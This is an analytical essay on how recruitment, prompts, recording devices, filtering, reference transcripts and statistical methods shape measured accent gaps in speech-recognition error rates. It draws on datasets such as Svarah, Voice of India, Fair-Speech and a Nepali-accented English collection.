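An accent gap is the difference between two error rates, each measured on a particular set of recordings. Someone chose the speakers, the prompts, the recording app, the clips to keep and the reference transcripts. If these choices matter as much as accent, two tests of the same accent could give very different error rates, and rescoring old output could change a gap without any new recordings.

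Bhogale and colleagues, who built the Indian-language test Vimarsha, describe two opposite biases. Clean recordings make recognisers look better than they are in daily use, while reference transcripts that allow only one spelling make them look worse. Either bias changes the measured gap between two groups if it affects one group more than the other.

### Whom recruiters reach

Javed and colleagues recruited Svarah's speakers through a network of professional translators and asked for people fluent in English. This is a practical way to find Bodo or Konkani speakers who can answer questions in English, but every speaker they recruited had a degree. If less schooling raises error rates, the error rates measured on Svarah are too low for Indian English as a whole. For example, if a recogniser had a WER of 8% for graduates and 20% for everyone else, and a third of English speakers were graduates,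 the true average would be 16%, but a test of graduates alone would give 8%.

*NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a speech translation test that includes Nigerian-accented English, probably has the same bias. Its coordinators worked in academic settings and recruited mostly from their own universities, communities, friends and families. Forty people recorded the English part.

Recruiters can also raise the measured error rate by choosing speakers with strong accents. For *AccentDB*, Ahamad, Anand and Bhargava (2020) recorded eight Indians chosen for their strong accents in daily conversation. All eight had a master's degree or a doctorate and had used English for at least 17 years. Their education should make them easier to recognise than most Indian speakers of English, but their accents should make them harder, so we cannot tell whether their average error rate is higher or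 lower than that of the wider group. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022), which tested software that identifies people by voice, excluded public figures from non-English-speaking countries if they sounded close to native. Any gap measured on the remaining speakers applies only to people from those countries who have noticeable accents.

Open volunteering has its own bias. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) points out that contributing to a crowdsourced collection such as Common Voice takes free time, technical skill and access to a device. People with all three probably have better phones than average, which would lower the error rate.

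### What speakers have to read

Common Voice, AccentDB and NaijaS2ST all use recordings of people reading sentences aloud. This leaves out anyone who can't read English, which probably lowers the measured error rate. Reading aloud also lowers the error rate because speakers don't have to plan what to say, so they pause and restart less. But misread words count as recognition errors, which could outweigh this benefit for weak readers.

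The wording of the prompts also affects the measured gap. On Svarah's Wikipedia sentences, Whisper large had a WER of 6.2% and NVIDIA's large Conformer 12.6%. On its everyday requests, such as paying 1,000 rupees from a numbered bank account, their WERs were 11.2% and 23.3%. Javed and colleagues blame the brand names, bank names and document numbers in the requests, which they think are hard to recognise in an Indian accent. These names and numbers may be hard to recognise in any accent, but Svarah can't show this because no L1 speakers recorded the same requests. If so, comparing these requests with an American audiobook would exaggerate the effect of accent.

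*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of speech in Indian languages that prompts people with pictures instead of sentences to read. Coordinators travelled around 165 districts and showed people photographs of local and general subjects. Each person said whatever came to mind for 10 to 20 seconds, in the language they speak at home. People who can't read and speakers of languages with no written form could therefore take part. The project collected 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people. The method doesn't depend on the language, so it would also work for L2 English.

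Picture prompts have drawbacks. The speech must be transcribed by hand, and the project has done so for only 2,043 hours. People also say different things about the same picture, so researchers can't compare two accents on identical sentences. Pictures also don't remove selection altogether, because the contractors accepted speakers only if a sample recording met their quality standards.

Coordinators also noted each speaker's education and phone model, which researchers need to separate the effect of education from that of the device. The project's list of metadata released with each clip includes neither.

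### The recording app

Svarah's speakers needed an Android phone to run the recording app, Karya. The app played each recording back, and the instructions told speakers to check for background noise and make sure their voice was clear at half volume. People using a voice assistant don't usually repeat a request until the recording is clean, so this step probably makes the measured error rate lower than in ordinary use.

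Maltais and colleagues had their Nigerian speakers record in quiet places using the messaging app Telegram. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, so background noise was faint. Ahamad and colleagues used a soundproof booth, a good microphone and a separate recorder, then cut out sneezes and giggles. A booth is good for studying accent because it keeps the channel constant, but recordings made there provide little evidence of how well a recogniser would work on a phone in a market.

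Voice of India tests speech recognition in Indian languages. According to *Building Voice of India* (2026), by Josh Talks, the company that recruited the speakers, the team deliberately recorded over a narrowband telephone channel to match the way many Indians use voice services. This should raise error rates compared with a test recorded in an app.

### Clips that never reach the test

After recording, researchers usually remove some of the audio. Bhogale and colleagues dropped Voice of India clips that scored poorly on DNSMOS, an audio-quality program. Josh Talks describes a less strict rule that keeps some noisy audio, typically 3 to 7% of the clips in each language. Neither reports the share of noisy clips before filtering, so readers can't tell how much easier filtering made the test. The team also dropped clips entirely in English, so the test includes English only as words mixed into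 other languages.

The team then made the test harder by favouring clips with rare words. A word that appeared no more than 100 times in the collection had a weight of 50, and one that appeared more than 1,000 times had a weight of 0.5. A clip's score was the average weight of its words. A clip of ten common words scored 0.5, but replacing one with a rare word raised the score to (50 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 5.45. Rare words are harder for a recogniser to predict, so favouring them should raise WER.

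For NaijaS2ST, Maltais and colleagues checked three to five recordings from each reader. If a reader in the test portion consistently had a noisy background, a poor microphone or low volume, they discarded that person's recordings and had someone new read the same sentences, which left people with consistently poor recordings out of the test. The checks also removed 24% of the training recordings for Nigerian Pidgin, 17% for English and 3% for Yoruba, so one quality standard can exclude much more of one group's speech than another's.

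*Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems* discarded very noisy recordings so as not to mistake poor audio for an effect of accent. This filtering makes sense for measuring how accent affects recognition, but it is the wrong choice for measuring how many errors people encounter in practice, because poor audio contributes to those errors.

Quality filters can also exclude accented speech by mistake. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) tested UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural speech sounds to people, on real recordings of Japanese learners of English. It gave lower scores to less proficient speakers. The rank correlation between proficiency and score was 0.42, and it rose to 0.55 after they cleaned up the audio, so background noise doesn't explain the pattern. Other researchers use UTMOS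 to choose recordings for speech collections. A collection filtered this way would keep the milder accents and make the gap look smaller than it is.

DNSMOS seems safer. It scored the Japanese learners at 3.16 and American speakers at 3.26, but the Americans had recorded in a studio and the learners at various universities. After the clean-up, the scores were 3.30 and 3.34. This evidence comes from one accent, but it suggests that Voice of India's filter mainly removed bad audio.

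Human checkers can also favour familiar accents. When Onda and colleagues asked native English speakers to rate how natural the cleaned recordings sounded, the Americans averaged 4.28 out of 5 and the Japanese learners 2.75. Japanese listeners gave the learners 3.33. In Common Voice, volunteers judge whether a clip matches its sentence. As *Common Voice* (2019) explains, up to three people listen to each clip, and two votes against it are enough to reject it. Suppose each listener has a probability p of wrongly voting against a correct reading, and the listeners judge independently. The chance of rejection is

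3p² − 2p³

If each volunteer has a 10% chance of misjudging a correct reading in a familiar accent, volunteers reject 2.8% of those readings. If the chance is 30% for an unfamiliar accent, they reject 21.6%. Tripling the chance of a misjudgment therefore removes nearly eight times the share of correct clips. The rejected clips are probably the ones with the strongest accents, so the remaining clips would understate the gap.

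### Who writes the reference transcript

Svarah's transcribers were students at the researchers' institute who had been to English-medium schools, whereas Vaani's had to come from the same district as the speaker. A transcriber who doesn't know an accent may mishear a name or correct the grammar, and each such change counts as a recogniser error, which widens the measured gap. In Mishra and Gorana's study, city transcribers' corrections accounted for the whole apparent gap between rural and urban students speaking English.

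Software now often writes the first draft of a transcript, which can lower the error rate of any system that makes similar mistakes. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers Central Kurdish speech-synthesis work in which one recogniser drafted the training transcripts and later scored the synthetic speech. A voice trained on transcripts with that recogniser's usual mistakes would score well on such a test.

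Voice of India may have a mild form of this problem. The first drafts of its transcripts came from IndicConformer in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, and from adapted versions of Whisper in the other eleven languages. IndicConformer was also one of the systems tested. It had a lower WER than Gemini 3 Pro in the four languages it had drafted and a higher WER in all the others. Its WER was at most 1.6 points higher than that of the leading system, Sarvam Audio, in those four languages and at least 3.2 points higher in the rest.

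Bhogale and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. One possible innocent explanation is that they used IndicConformer for those languages because it was already good at them. Native speakers also checked every draft several times, but they had no reason to change acceptable spellings, so some of IndicConformer's spellings probably remained.

Voice of India could also add accepted answers when systems agreed. The team flagged a passage if at least four of the eight best systems gave the same words and those words were not already accepted. When the meaning was far from the reference, people listened to the clip and accepted the systems' version too if they judged the audio ambiguous. Faint sounds that people had left out but at least four systems had transcribed became optional words.

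Both rules lower WER, especially when a system agrees with the majority. The risk for dialect speakers is that several systems trained on standard speech could replace a dialect word with the same standard one, and a reviewer who didn't know the dialect might accept it. The human review should catch many of these cases, but the team doesn't report how often reviewers accepted the systems' version.

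### One word, several spellings

Even careful transcribers write the same speech differently. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 Indian languages. The corrected versions had an average WER of 20.4% when scored against the original human transcripts. Some of the differences came from human mistakes or unclear audio, but many were equally valid spellings.

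The researchers then listed the acceptable spellings of each word and counted any of them as correct. This lowered the WER of the recogniser Canary by 6.3 points on average. The gap between Canary and the less accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 18.1 to 11.5 points, and in Tamil it shrank from 17.4 to 4.3. Averaged over the systems tested, WER fell by about 14 points in Tamil and Malayalam but only about 5 in Gujarati and Marathi. Strict scoring had therefore made Tamil speakers seem harder to recognise, relative to Gujarati speakers, than they were.

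Hindi spelling is more standardised, but the problem remains. Josh Talks gives the example of a five-word sentence meaning "he went to the doctor". If the reference has "doctor" in Latin letters and the recogniser writes it in the Hindi script, the WER is 20% even though every word is right.

For *VAANI Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) had three people transcribe each of 5,050 Hindi clips. A word counted as correct if it matched any of the three transcripts. The average WER of ten systems was 24.8% with one reference transcript, 19.7% with two and 17.8% with three. With one, the Vaani clips were harder than those in Lahaja, another Hindi test, for all five systems compared. With three, they ranged from slightly harder to six points easier, depending on the system. However, the Lahaja clips still had one reference each, so the second comparison makes Vaani look easier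 relative to Lahaja.

English spelling is more settled, but English transcripts still differ in style. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) compared recognisers' output with references written in opposing styles. They concluded that published WERs probably overstate content errors by a lot.

This could also widen an accent gap in English. Standard scoring tools treat "colour" and "color" as the same word, but they may not treat "Laxmi" and "Lakshmi" as the same name, or "one lakh" as 100,000. Indian speakers use such words far more often than the Americans they are usually compared with, so strict scoring probably adds more false errors to their transcripts.

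### The comparison group

The choice of comparison speakers can change a gap as much as the choice of accented speakers. Whisper large's WER on Svarah was 2.7 times its WER on LibriSpeech and 4.5 times its WER on L1 speakers from the Speech Accent Archive. For WavLM, the ratios were 9.9 and 3.7, so LibriSpeech gave the larger gap. Someone could therefore choose a baseline to make the gap look larger or smaller.

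Ahamad and colleagues generated the "native" American, Australian, British and Welsh voices in AccentDB with Amazon Polly, a speech-synthesis service. They trained software to tell their Indian speakers from the non-Indian voices, and it was right 100% of the time. It may have learned to recognise Indian accents, but it could have got the same score by telling human speech from synthetic speech.

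Maltais and colleagues used real people for their British comparison, but only four of them, from southern England. They recorded on laptops with good microphones, while the Nigerian speakers had used Telegram. Both groups read the same sentences, which several systems then translated into Nigerian languages. These are the average scores for translation quality, where higher is better:

| System | British English | Nigerian English |
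|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, then Tiny Aya | 48.2 | 30.3 |
| Omnilingual ASR, then NLLB | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1, with examples | 65.4 | 67.7 |

The first two systems use the same recogniser and differ only in the program that translates its transcript, yet the gap is 18 points with one and 4 with the other. Gemini 3.1 did slightly better on the Nigerian speakers. Maltais and colleagues conclude that Gemini handles accents better. They may be right, but the difference in microphones could also have hurt the first two systems more.

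Accent labels also affect comparisons. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* notes that the English part of Common Voice separated "Scottish English" from "England English" but had a single broad category for the United States. Poor recognition of one American accent would be hidden in the US average, while poor recognition of Scottish English would be visible in its own results.

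### Fifty-seven speakers from Nepal

The Nepali-accented English dataset, published in November 2026, combines many of these choices in one small test. Dahal and Dahal collected it through a website that asked each of 57 people for 22 recordings: eleven sentences chosen to cover the sounds of English, ten sentences on subjects such as technology, history and health, and one free answer about a hobby or interest.

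The speakers were an unusual group. 88% had at least a bachelor's degree, 54% worked in engineering or technology, and 79% were aged 18 to 30. The other 12% had finished higher secondary school, so the sample includes no one who left school early. Three quarters were Brahmin or Chhetri, historically privileged groups in Nepal, and only one speaker was Dalit. Dahal and Dahal acknowledge that the sample is mostly young and highly educated.

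Dahal and Dahal listened to three recordings from each speaker and rated the sound as clean for 29 speakers, mildly noisy for 24, noisy for three and bad for one. For the read sentences, the reference transcript appears to be the displayed text. For the free answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the reference transcript, and Dahal and Dahal describe no human check of it.

This could bias the result either way. If Gemini mistranscribed a word, a recogniser that got it right would be scored as making an error, while one that made the same mistake would not. If Gemini found no intelligible speech in a segment, that segment added nothing to the reference, so any words another recogniser wrote there would count as insertions.

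Dahal and Dahal tested four open-source models and set the results beside the scores that the developers had published for LibriSpeech:

| Model | Nepali-accented English | LibriSpeech clean, from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 38.15% | 3.0% |
| Conformer Large | 38.3% | 2.2% |
| Conformer Small | 46.0% | 3.7% |
| Whisper Small | 55.0% | 3.43% |

The LibriSpeech column is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a Nepali accent. Its speakers are audiobook readers whom LibriSpeech's creators selected partly for low error rates. Many developers train on other LibriSpeech recordings, so the test portion resembles their models' training data. The scores come from model cards, the information pages that developers publish with their models. Each developer chose its own rules for numbers, punctuation and spelling, and nobody reran the models with the rules used for the Nepali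 recordings. Dahal and Dahal acknowledge this difference in rules and describe the comparison as a rough reference, not an estimate of the effect of accent.

### Why Svarah gives a quarter of the error rate

Svarah offers a closer comparison because it includes Indian speakers whose first language is Nepali. Whisper large had a WER of 9.8% on them, compared with 38.15% on the speakers from Nepal. The large Conformer had 20.5%, compared with 38.3%. Both groups are educated people who speak English as well as Nepali, but the error rate for the speakers from Nepal is about four times as high with Whisper and nearly twice as high with the Conformer.

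| Possible reason | Svarah's Nepali group | The dataset from Nepal | Can researchers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | A handful of people living in India | 57 people from Nepal | Only with new recordings of both groups |
| Prompts | Wikipedia sentences, questions, everyday requests | 21 sentences and one free answer | Yes, by scoring each type of prompt separately |
| Devices | Android phones | Any device that can open the website | Partly, by scoring only the 29 clean speakers |
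| References | Written by people | Displayed text and Gemini's transcripts | Yes, by having people transcribe a sample |
| Text normalisation | Rules not given | Rules not given | Yes, by rescoring both with one program |
| Model version | Whisper large as of 2023 | Whisper Large, version not given | Yes, by running one version on both |

Both sets of recordings are public, so most of these checks would take only days. Simple arithmetic already makes some of the explanations less likely.

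Noise can't account for much of the error. Even if Whisper got every word wrong for the four people with noisy or bad recordings, the other 53 would still have an average WER of about 33%, assuming each speaker contributed the same number of words.

Gemini's reference transcripts are also unlikely to be the main cause. If Whisper's WER on the sentences was 9.8%, as in Svarah, and every word of the free answers counted as an error, the free answers would have to make up 31% of all the words for the total WER to reach 38.15%. They could make up that much, but Gemini 3.1 Pro would not get every word wrong.

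A different version of Whisper might change Whisper's result, but it can't explain why the Conformer's error rate nearly doubled. Both teams appear to have used the same large Conformer from NVIDIA.

Formatting could matter much more. Whisper writes capitals, punctuation and digits, while the Conformer writes plain lower-case words. If the reference is "the bus to pokhara leaves at seven" and Whisper writes "The bus to Pokhara leaves at 7.", then without normalisation "The", "Pokhara" and "7." all count as errors, and a perfect transcript has a WER of 43%. This might explain why Whisper, which usually does better than the Conformer, had almost the same error rate in the dataset from Nepal. In Svarah's Nepali group, Whisper made half as many errors as the Conformer.

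Plain references wouldn't penalise the Conformer in this way, so its 38.3% error rate needs another explanation. Some people may have misread or skipped sentences, or the website may have attached recordings to the wrong text. Such mistakes would raise the error rate of every model. Dahal and Dahal don't describe checking the read recordings against the prompts. Listening to a hundred of them would probably show whether they match.

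People who grew up in Nepal may also pronounce English differently from Nepali speakers in India, and Svarah includes so few Nepali speakers that those it has may have been unusually easy to recognise. But 38% is a very high error rate for graduates reading sentences in fairly quiet rooms. Whisper large had a WER of only 11.6% for Bodo speakers, its worst group in Svarah. Until someone rescores the recordings, 38% is better treated as a result for this dataset than as the error rate for a Nepali accent.

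### What a flawed benchmark can still show

The people who build these tests can reasonably reply that before Dahal and Dahal's dataset, researchers had no dedicated test of English speakers from Nepal, and a developer could assume that a model with a WER of 3% on audiobooks would work for them. Even if half of the measured errors were scoring mistakes, Whisper's WER would still be 19%, which is high enough to investigate.

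Some failures are also too large for any of these biases to explain. On Voice of India's Assamese clips, GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 94.7% and Sarvam Audio 12.7%. Both systems were tested on the same recordings and scored against the same reference transcripts, so poor microphones or unusual speakers can't account for the 82-point difference. The ranking of systems can also stay the same when the scoring changes. When Pulikodan and colleagues added reference transcripts to their Hindi test, the ranking of the ten systems didn't change.

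A biased sample can strengthen a warning about poor recognition. Svarah's speakers were fluent graduates who had checked their own recordings for noise, so a recogniser that does badly on them will probably do worse on people with less schooling and noisier phones. The Nepali dataset supports this argument less well, because its choice of speakers probably lowers the error rate while its unchecked reference transcripts may raise it.

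This defence supports the claim that a system fails on certain recordings, but it doesn't show that accent is the reason. To show that, Dahal and Dahal would need to have L1 speakers record the same sentences through the same website, and score both groups with the same program.

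## Whether the gaps remain when other differences are held constant

Suppose that an invented recogniser has these WERs for people with and without a degree:

| | WER on a good phone | WER on a poor phone | Share with a good phone | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 8% | 14% | 90% | 8.6% |
| Non-graduates | 10% | 16% | 20% | 14.8% |

The raw gap in word error rate (WER) between the groups is 6.2 points, but between people with the same kind of phone it is 2 points. Phones account for the other 4.2 points, because the share of people with a good phone is 70 percentage points higher among graduates and a good phone lowers WER by 6 points (0.7 × 6 = 4.2).

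Both gaps are correct. A bank about to launch a voice service needs the raw gap, because its customers will use the phones they own. An engineer needs the 2-point gap to estimate how much of the gap would remain if everyone had a good phone. A government deciding whether to keep children in school longer may need a figure in between, because schooling also causes part of the 4.2 points if it leads to better jobs and, through them, better phones.

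Adjusting for other differences can also remove part of the effect being measured. If schooling affects recognition mainly by making people more fluent in English, comparing only equally fluent people would hide most of the effect of schooling. A fair comparison also needs people with every combination of the characteristics being compared. If no non-graduate had a good phone, nobody could measure the 10% in the table, though a statistical program might still produce an estimate based on the assumption that phones affect both groups equally.

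Most published gaps, including the one Bhogale and colleagues found between Indian-language speakers with and without schooling, have not been adjusted for other differences between speakers. For English, researchers have tested the effect of such adjustment most thoroughly on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of American voice commands.

### An American test in which L2 speakers did better

Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record themselves on mobile devices for Fair-Speech, the dataset presented in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. The speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words, so differences in wording could explain some of any gap. Ginjala and colleagues incorrectly describe the speakers as reading identical sentences, which would rule out wording as a cause.

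The speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. These are some of the WERs for Whisper large-v2:

| Group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|
| English as first language (L1) | 482 | 6.11% |
| Another first language (L2) | 111 | 3.78% |
| Income up to $50,000 | 335 | 5.40% |
| Income of $50,000 to $100,000 | 217 | 6.38% |
| Income above $100,000 | 41 | 3.62% |
| Women | 321 | 3.86% |
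| Men | 272 | 7.91% |
| Aged 31 to 45 | 285 | 7.48% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 129 | 3.65% |
| Black | 180 | 9.52% |
| White | 124 | 3.96% |

Speech recognition made about 60% more errors for L1 speakers than for L2 speakers, the opposite of what most studies find. It made the most errors for people with middle incomes and the fewest for the richest.

The result also depends on the recogniser. A Meta system trained on over two million hours of social media video had almost the same WER for L1 speakers (4.66%) and L2 speakers (4.71%). Its WER was highest for the poorest group (4.95%), lower for the middle group (4.54%) and lowest for the richest (3.07%).

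### A model of errors, term by term

Recordings by one person tend to have similar error rates, so they, like the Indian professors' lectures, can't count as separate evidence about a group. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) accounts for this by resampling whole blocks of recordings, such as all those by one speaker, to estimate how much a result could vary by chance.

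Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a regression that can also adjust for other differences between groups. It treats the number of word errors in each recording as a random count around an expected value λ:

log λᵢⱼ = log Nᵢⱼ + μ_group(i) + rᵢ + θ · xᵢⱼ

Here i is the speaker and j is one of that speaker's recordings.

- Nᵢⱼ is the number of words in the reference transcript. A recording twice as long should have twice as many errors.
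- μ is the effect of the group, such as L1 or L2, which the researchers want to measure. Statisticians call it a fixed effect.
- rᵢ is how much harder or easier this speaker is to recognise than others in the group. The model assumes that these values follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width, σ. This is the random effect, and a model with both kinds is a mixed-effects model.
- xᵢⱼ stands for anything else the researchers want to hold constant, such as age or background noise, and θ is the size of its effect.

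The counts follow a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit and so allows for a WER above 100%.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each term raises or lowers the expected errors by some proportion. Suppose that a typical speaker in one group has a WER of 5%. A ten-word command then has 0.5 expected errors. If another speaker in the group has an r of 0.4, we multiply by e^0.4, or 1.49, which gives 0.75. If the recording is also noisy and noise has a θ of 0.1, we multiply by 1.11, which gives about 0.82. To compare two groups, we take e to the power of the difference between their μ values. This gives the ratio of their expected errors when the other terms are equal, and a ratio of 1 means there is no gap.

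Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate, so a correct test should find a "significant" gap about 5% of the time. In one setup, a factor that raised errors by 11% affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. Comparing raw WERs produced a false gap in 83.3% of these simulations, and adjusting for the factor reduced that to 5.1%.

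Another simulation used groups of 100 speakers with 50 recordings each and a σ of 0.4. Ignoring which speaker made each recording produced false gaps 42.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the mixed-effects model.

Accounting for differences between speakers can also make a gap statistically non-significant. In Liu (2026), *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, the recogniser Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 3.21% for men and 4.47% for women on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a men-to-women ratio of 0.72. A mixed-effects model gave a ratio of 0.78, and the gap was no longer statistically significant because the 95% confidence interval, 0.60 to 1.01, included 1. This model counts added words separately from missing and replaced ones. It can also adjust for the meaning of each sentence, which moved the ratio to about 0.8.

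Liu concludes that individual speakers and sentences largely explain the original gap between men and women. But the estimate changed much less than the uncertainty around it. The test included only 40 speakers, too few to determine whether Qwen2-Audio recognises men and women equally well or makes about 20% fewer errors on men's speech.

### What the ratio of 0.82 means

Veliche and colleagues applied the mixed-effects model to the results of their large video-trained system. The ratio for first language was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.94). They list the groups as "L1, L2", and their other ratios divide the second group by the first, so the system apparently made 18% fewer errors for L2 speakers than for L1 speakers. This is odd because the two groups' raw WERs were almost equal.

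A few L2 speakers with very high error rates could explain the difference. For example, if nine L2 speakers had a WER of 3% and a tenth had 20%, while ten L1 speakers all had 4.7%, the ordinary average would be 4.7% for both groups. The model works with logarithms, which give very high values less weight, and on that scale the L2 average would be about 3.6%. The ratio of L2 to L1 would be roughly 0.77, even though the two groups had the same total number of errors. Veliche and colleagues don't show how error rates vary between L2 speakers, so this is only a possible explanation.

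The 0.82 is also not adjusted for ethnicity. The method can adjust for other characteristics, but the model Veliche and colleagues describe includes only the group being compared and the individual speaker. It can show that the gap is unlikely to be due to which speakers happened to be sampled, but the L1 and L2 speakers could still differ in ways unrelated to first language.

The income ratios should be read with more caution because they are inconsistent. Veliche and colleagues report 1.20 for the middle group relative to the poorest, and 0.72 for the richest relative to the middle. The product is 0.86 for the richest relative to the poorest, but the paper reports 1.14. The ratios for age and ethnicity multiply correctly, so the 1.14 may be inverted, comparing the poorest with the richest. Its confidence interval includes 1 either way.

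Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, built a public ranking of recognisers from a similar regression on a tenth of the Fair-Speech recordings. Their fairness score gives the best-recognised group 100 and the worst-recognised group 0, however large the gap between them. With two groups, error rates of 4% and 5% therefore produce the same initial score as 4% and 40%. If the gap is statistically significant, the score is multiplied by p/0.05, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not differ. A p of 0.001 reduces the score to 2% of its initial value. A larger sample makes p smaller for the same gap, so testing more people could make an unchanged recogniser look less fair.

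### Black native speakers and the L1 error rate

In May 2026 Felix Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, testing Whisper medium and two recognisers from the wav2vec 2.0 family. The results differed greatly between people aged 31 to 45 and those aged 46 to 65. Voices change little in middle age, so the researchers suspected that the groups differed in something other than age.

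The team then compared only groups that matched on every recorded characteristic except one. To study gender, for example, they compared men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income band and first language, and then combined the results of these comparisons. The differences by age and gender disappeared, and income had no consistent effect. But Black speakers had higher error rates than otherwise similar people, and White speakers had lower ones.

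Herron and colleagues then divided the L1 speakers by ethnicity. Black L1 speakers had higher error rates than every other group on all three recognisers. Among the remaining speakers, error rates did not differ consistently between L1 and L2. The high L1 error rate therefore came mainly from Black L1 speakers.

A calculation from Veliche and colleagues' Whisper large-v2 results supports the same conclusion. WER was 9.52% for Black participants and 6.11% for all L1 speakers. If every Black participant was an L1 speaker, they made about 36% of the L1 recordings, and the other L1 speakers averaged about 4.2%, assuming recordings of similar length. That is only 0.4 points above the L2 speakers, compared with a gap of 2.3 points when all L1 speakers are included.

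Accent could still matter, because many Black Americans speak African American English, and recognisers may have been trained on too little of it. The labels "L1" and "L2" don't separate accents that are common in the training data from those that are rare, and ethnicity doesn't do so reliably either. Herron and colleagues cite an earlier American study in which Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates similar to those of White speakers.

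The finding that age, gender and income effects fade is weaker than it sounds. Four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and two language groups make 336 combinations, but the study had only 593 people, so many combinations must have one speaker or none. Herron and colleagues say they can reasonably rule out broad effects of age, gender and income, but the study could easily have missed an income effect of a few points. They also removed speakers with extreme error rates, which makes the averages steadier but could hide people whom a recogniser fails completely.

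Among the L2 speakers, first language and ethnicity overlap too closely to separate their effects. All the native Mandarin speakers were Asian, and almost all the native Spanish speakers were Hispanic. More statistical adjustment can't solve this, because the collection lacks the speakers needed for comparison.

### Two sets of results from one recogniser

Newer recognisers have the same ethnic gap. Ginjala and colleagues report that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. Its WER was 5.1% for first-language English speakers and 4.6% for first-language Mandarin speakers. They too attribute the high error rate for first-language English speakers to ethnicity.

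Their Whisper results are harder to interpret. Both they and Veliche and colleagues tested Whisper small on Fair-Speech:

| Whisper small | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Veliche and colleagues | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 18.6% | 10.5% |

The WER for White speakers more than doubled, although the recogniser and the recordings should have been the same. The teams may have prepared the text or handled long recordings differently. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that larger versions of Whisper narrow the ethnic gap, because Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers. But if something in their set-up raised the WER for White speakers, much of that narrowing may not be real.

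They also calculate that Whisper small's WER was 15 times as high for native French speakers (14.3%) as for native Filipino speakers (1.0%). They include any language with at least 50 recordings, and the average participant made about 45, so each of these figures could come from just two people.

All this evidence comes from one American sample in which 81% of the speakers had English as their first language. The data don't include schooling. Veliche and colleagues use "geographic variation" to mean differences in income, so the published results don't show the effect of location either. The L2 speakers all lived in the United States and may have picked up some local pronunciation. Fair-Speech shows that raw comparisons can mislead, but it can't be used to reliably estimate the size of the accent gap in rural India or Nepal.

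### Counting each speaker once

Researchers usually calculate a group's WER by dividing its total errors by its total words, so people who record more count for more. Suppose one person makes 80 recordings with a WER of 30%, and two others make ten each with a WER of 5%. If every recording has the same number of words, the group's WER is 25%, while the average of the three people's WERs is 13.3%.

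Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker, because the aim is usually to learn about a group of people rather than a set of recordings. They first average the word error rates (WERs) of each person's recordings, which introduces a smaller distortion. If someone has one error in a two-word command and none in an 18-word message, their WERs of 50% and 0% average 25%. Dividing their errors by their total words gives 5%, which better describes how much of their speech the software got wrong.

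In Fair-Speech, most groups average 43 to 46 recordings per person, so one person is unlikely to dominate a large group. The greater problem is that the reported confidence intervals are too narrow, because Ginjala and colleagues resampled individual recordings as though each came from a different person. Qwen3-ASR's error rate for Black speakers was three times that for White speakers. A gap that large would probably still be clear with wider intervals, but the smaller differences between first languages might not be.

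### How many speakers a comparison needs

The number of speakers needed depends on the size of the gap and on how much people within a group differ from one another. For two groups of equal size, Herron and colleagues give this formula for n, the number of speakers in each:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, which measures how widely individual error rates spread around the average, and δ is the true gap. z_α depends on how often we are willing to report a gap when none exists, and is 1.96 for a 5% risk in a test that allows either group to do worse. z_β depends on how often we want to detect a real gap, and is 0.84 for detecting it 80% of the time. The two add up to 2.80, and 2 × 2.80² is 15.68.

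Herron and colleagues suggest a σ of 15 points, based on their own results. Detecting a 10-point gap would then require 15.68 × 15² / 10², or about 35 speakers per group. Their figure is also 35, which matches this two-sided calculation, but they describe the test as one-sided, meaning that it looks for a gap in one direction only. A one-sided test would need just 28 speakers per group.

| True gap | Speakers needed in each group |
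|---|---|
| 10 points | about 35 |
| 5 points | about 141 |
| 2 points | about 882 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many speakers. Detecting the 2-point gap in the invented example would take nearly 1,800 people in total, even if they all used the same phone. If error rates varied half as much from person to person, each figure in the table would fall to a quarter of its value.

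Recording each person for longer reduces the number of speakers needed, but only up to a point. If people's true error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and short recordings add random variation with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes 51 speakers per group. Recording four times as many words per person halves the random part to 5 points and reduces the number to 39. Unlimited recording would not reduce it below 35.

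When the groups are unequal, the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect is

δ = 2.80 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

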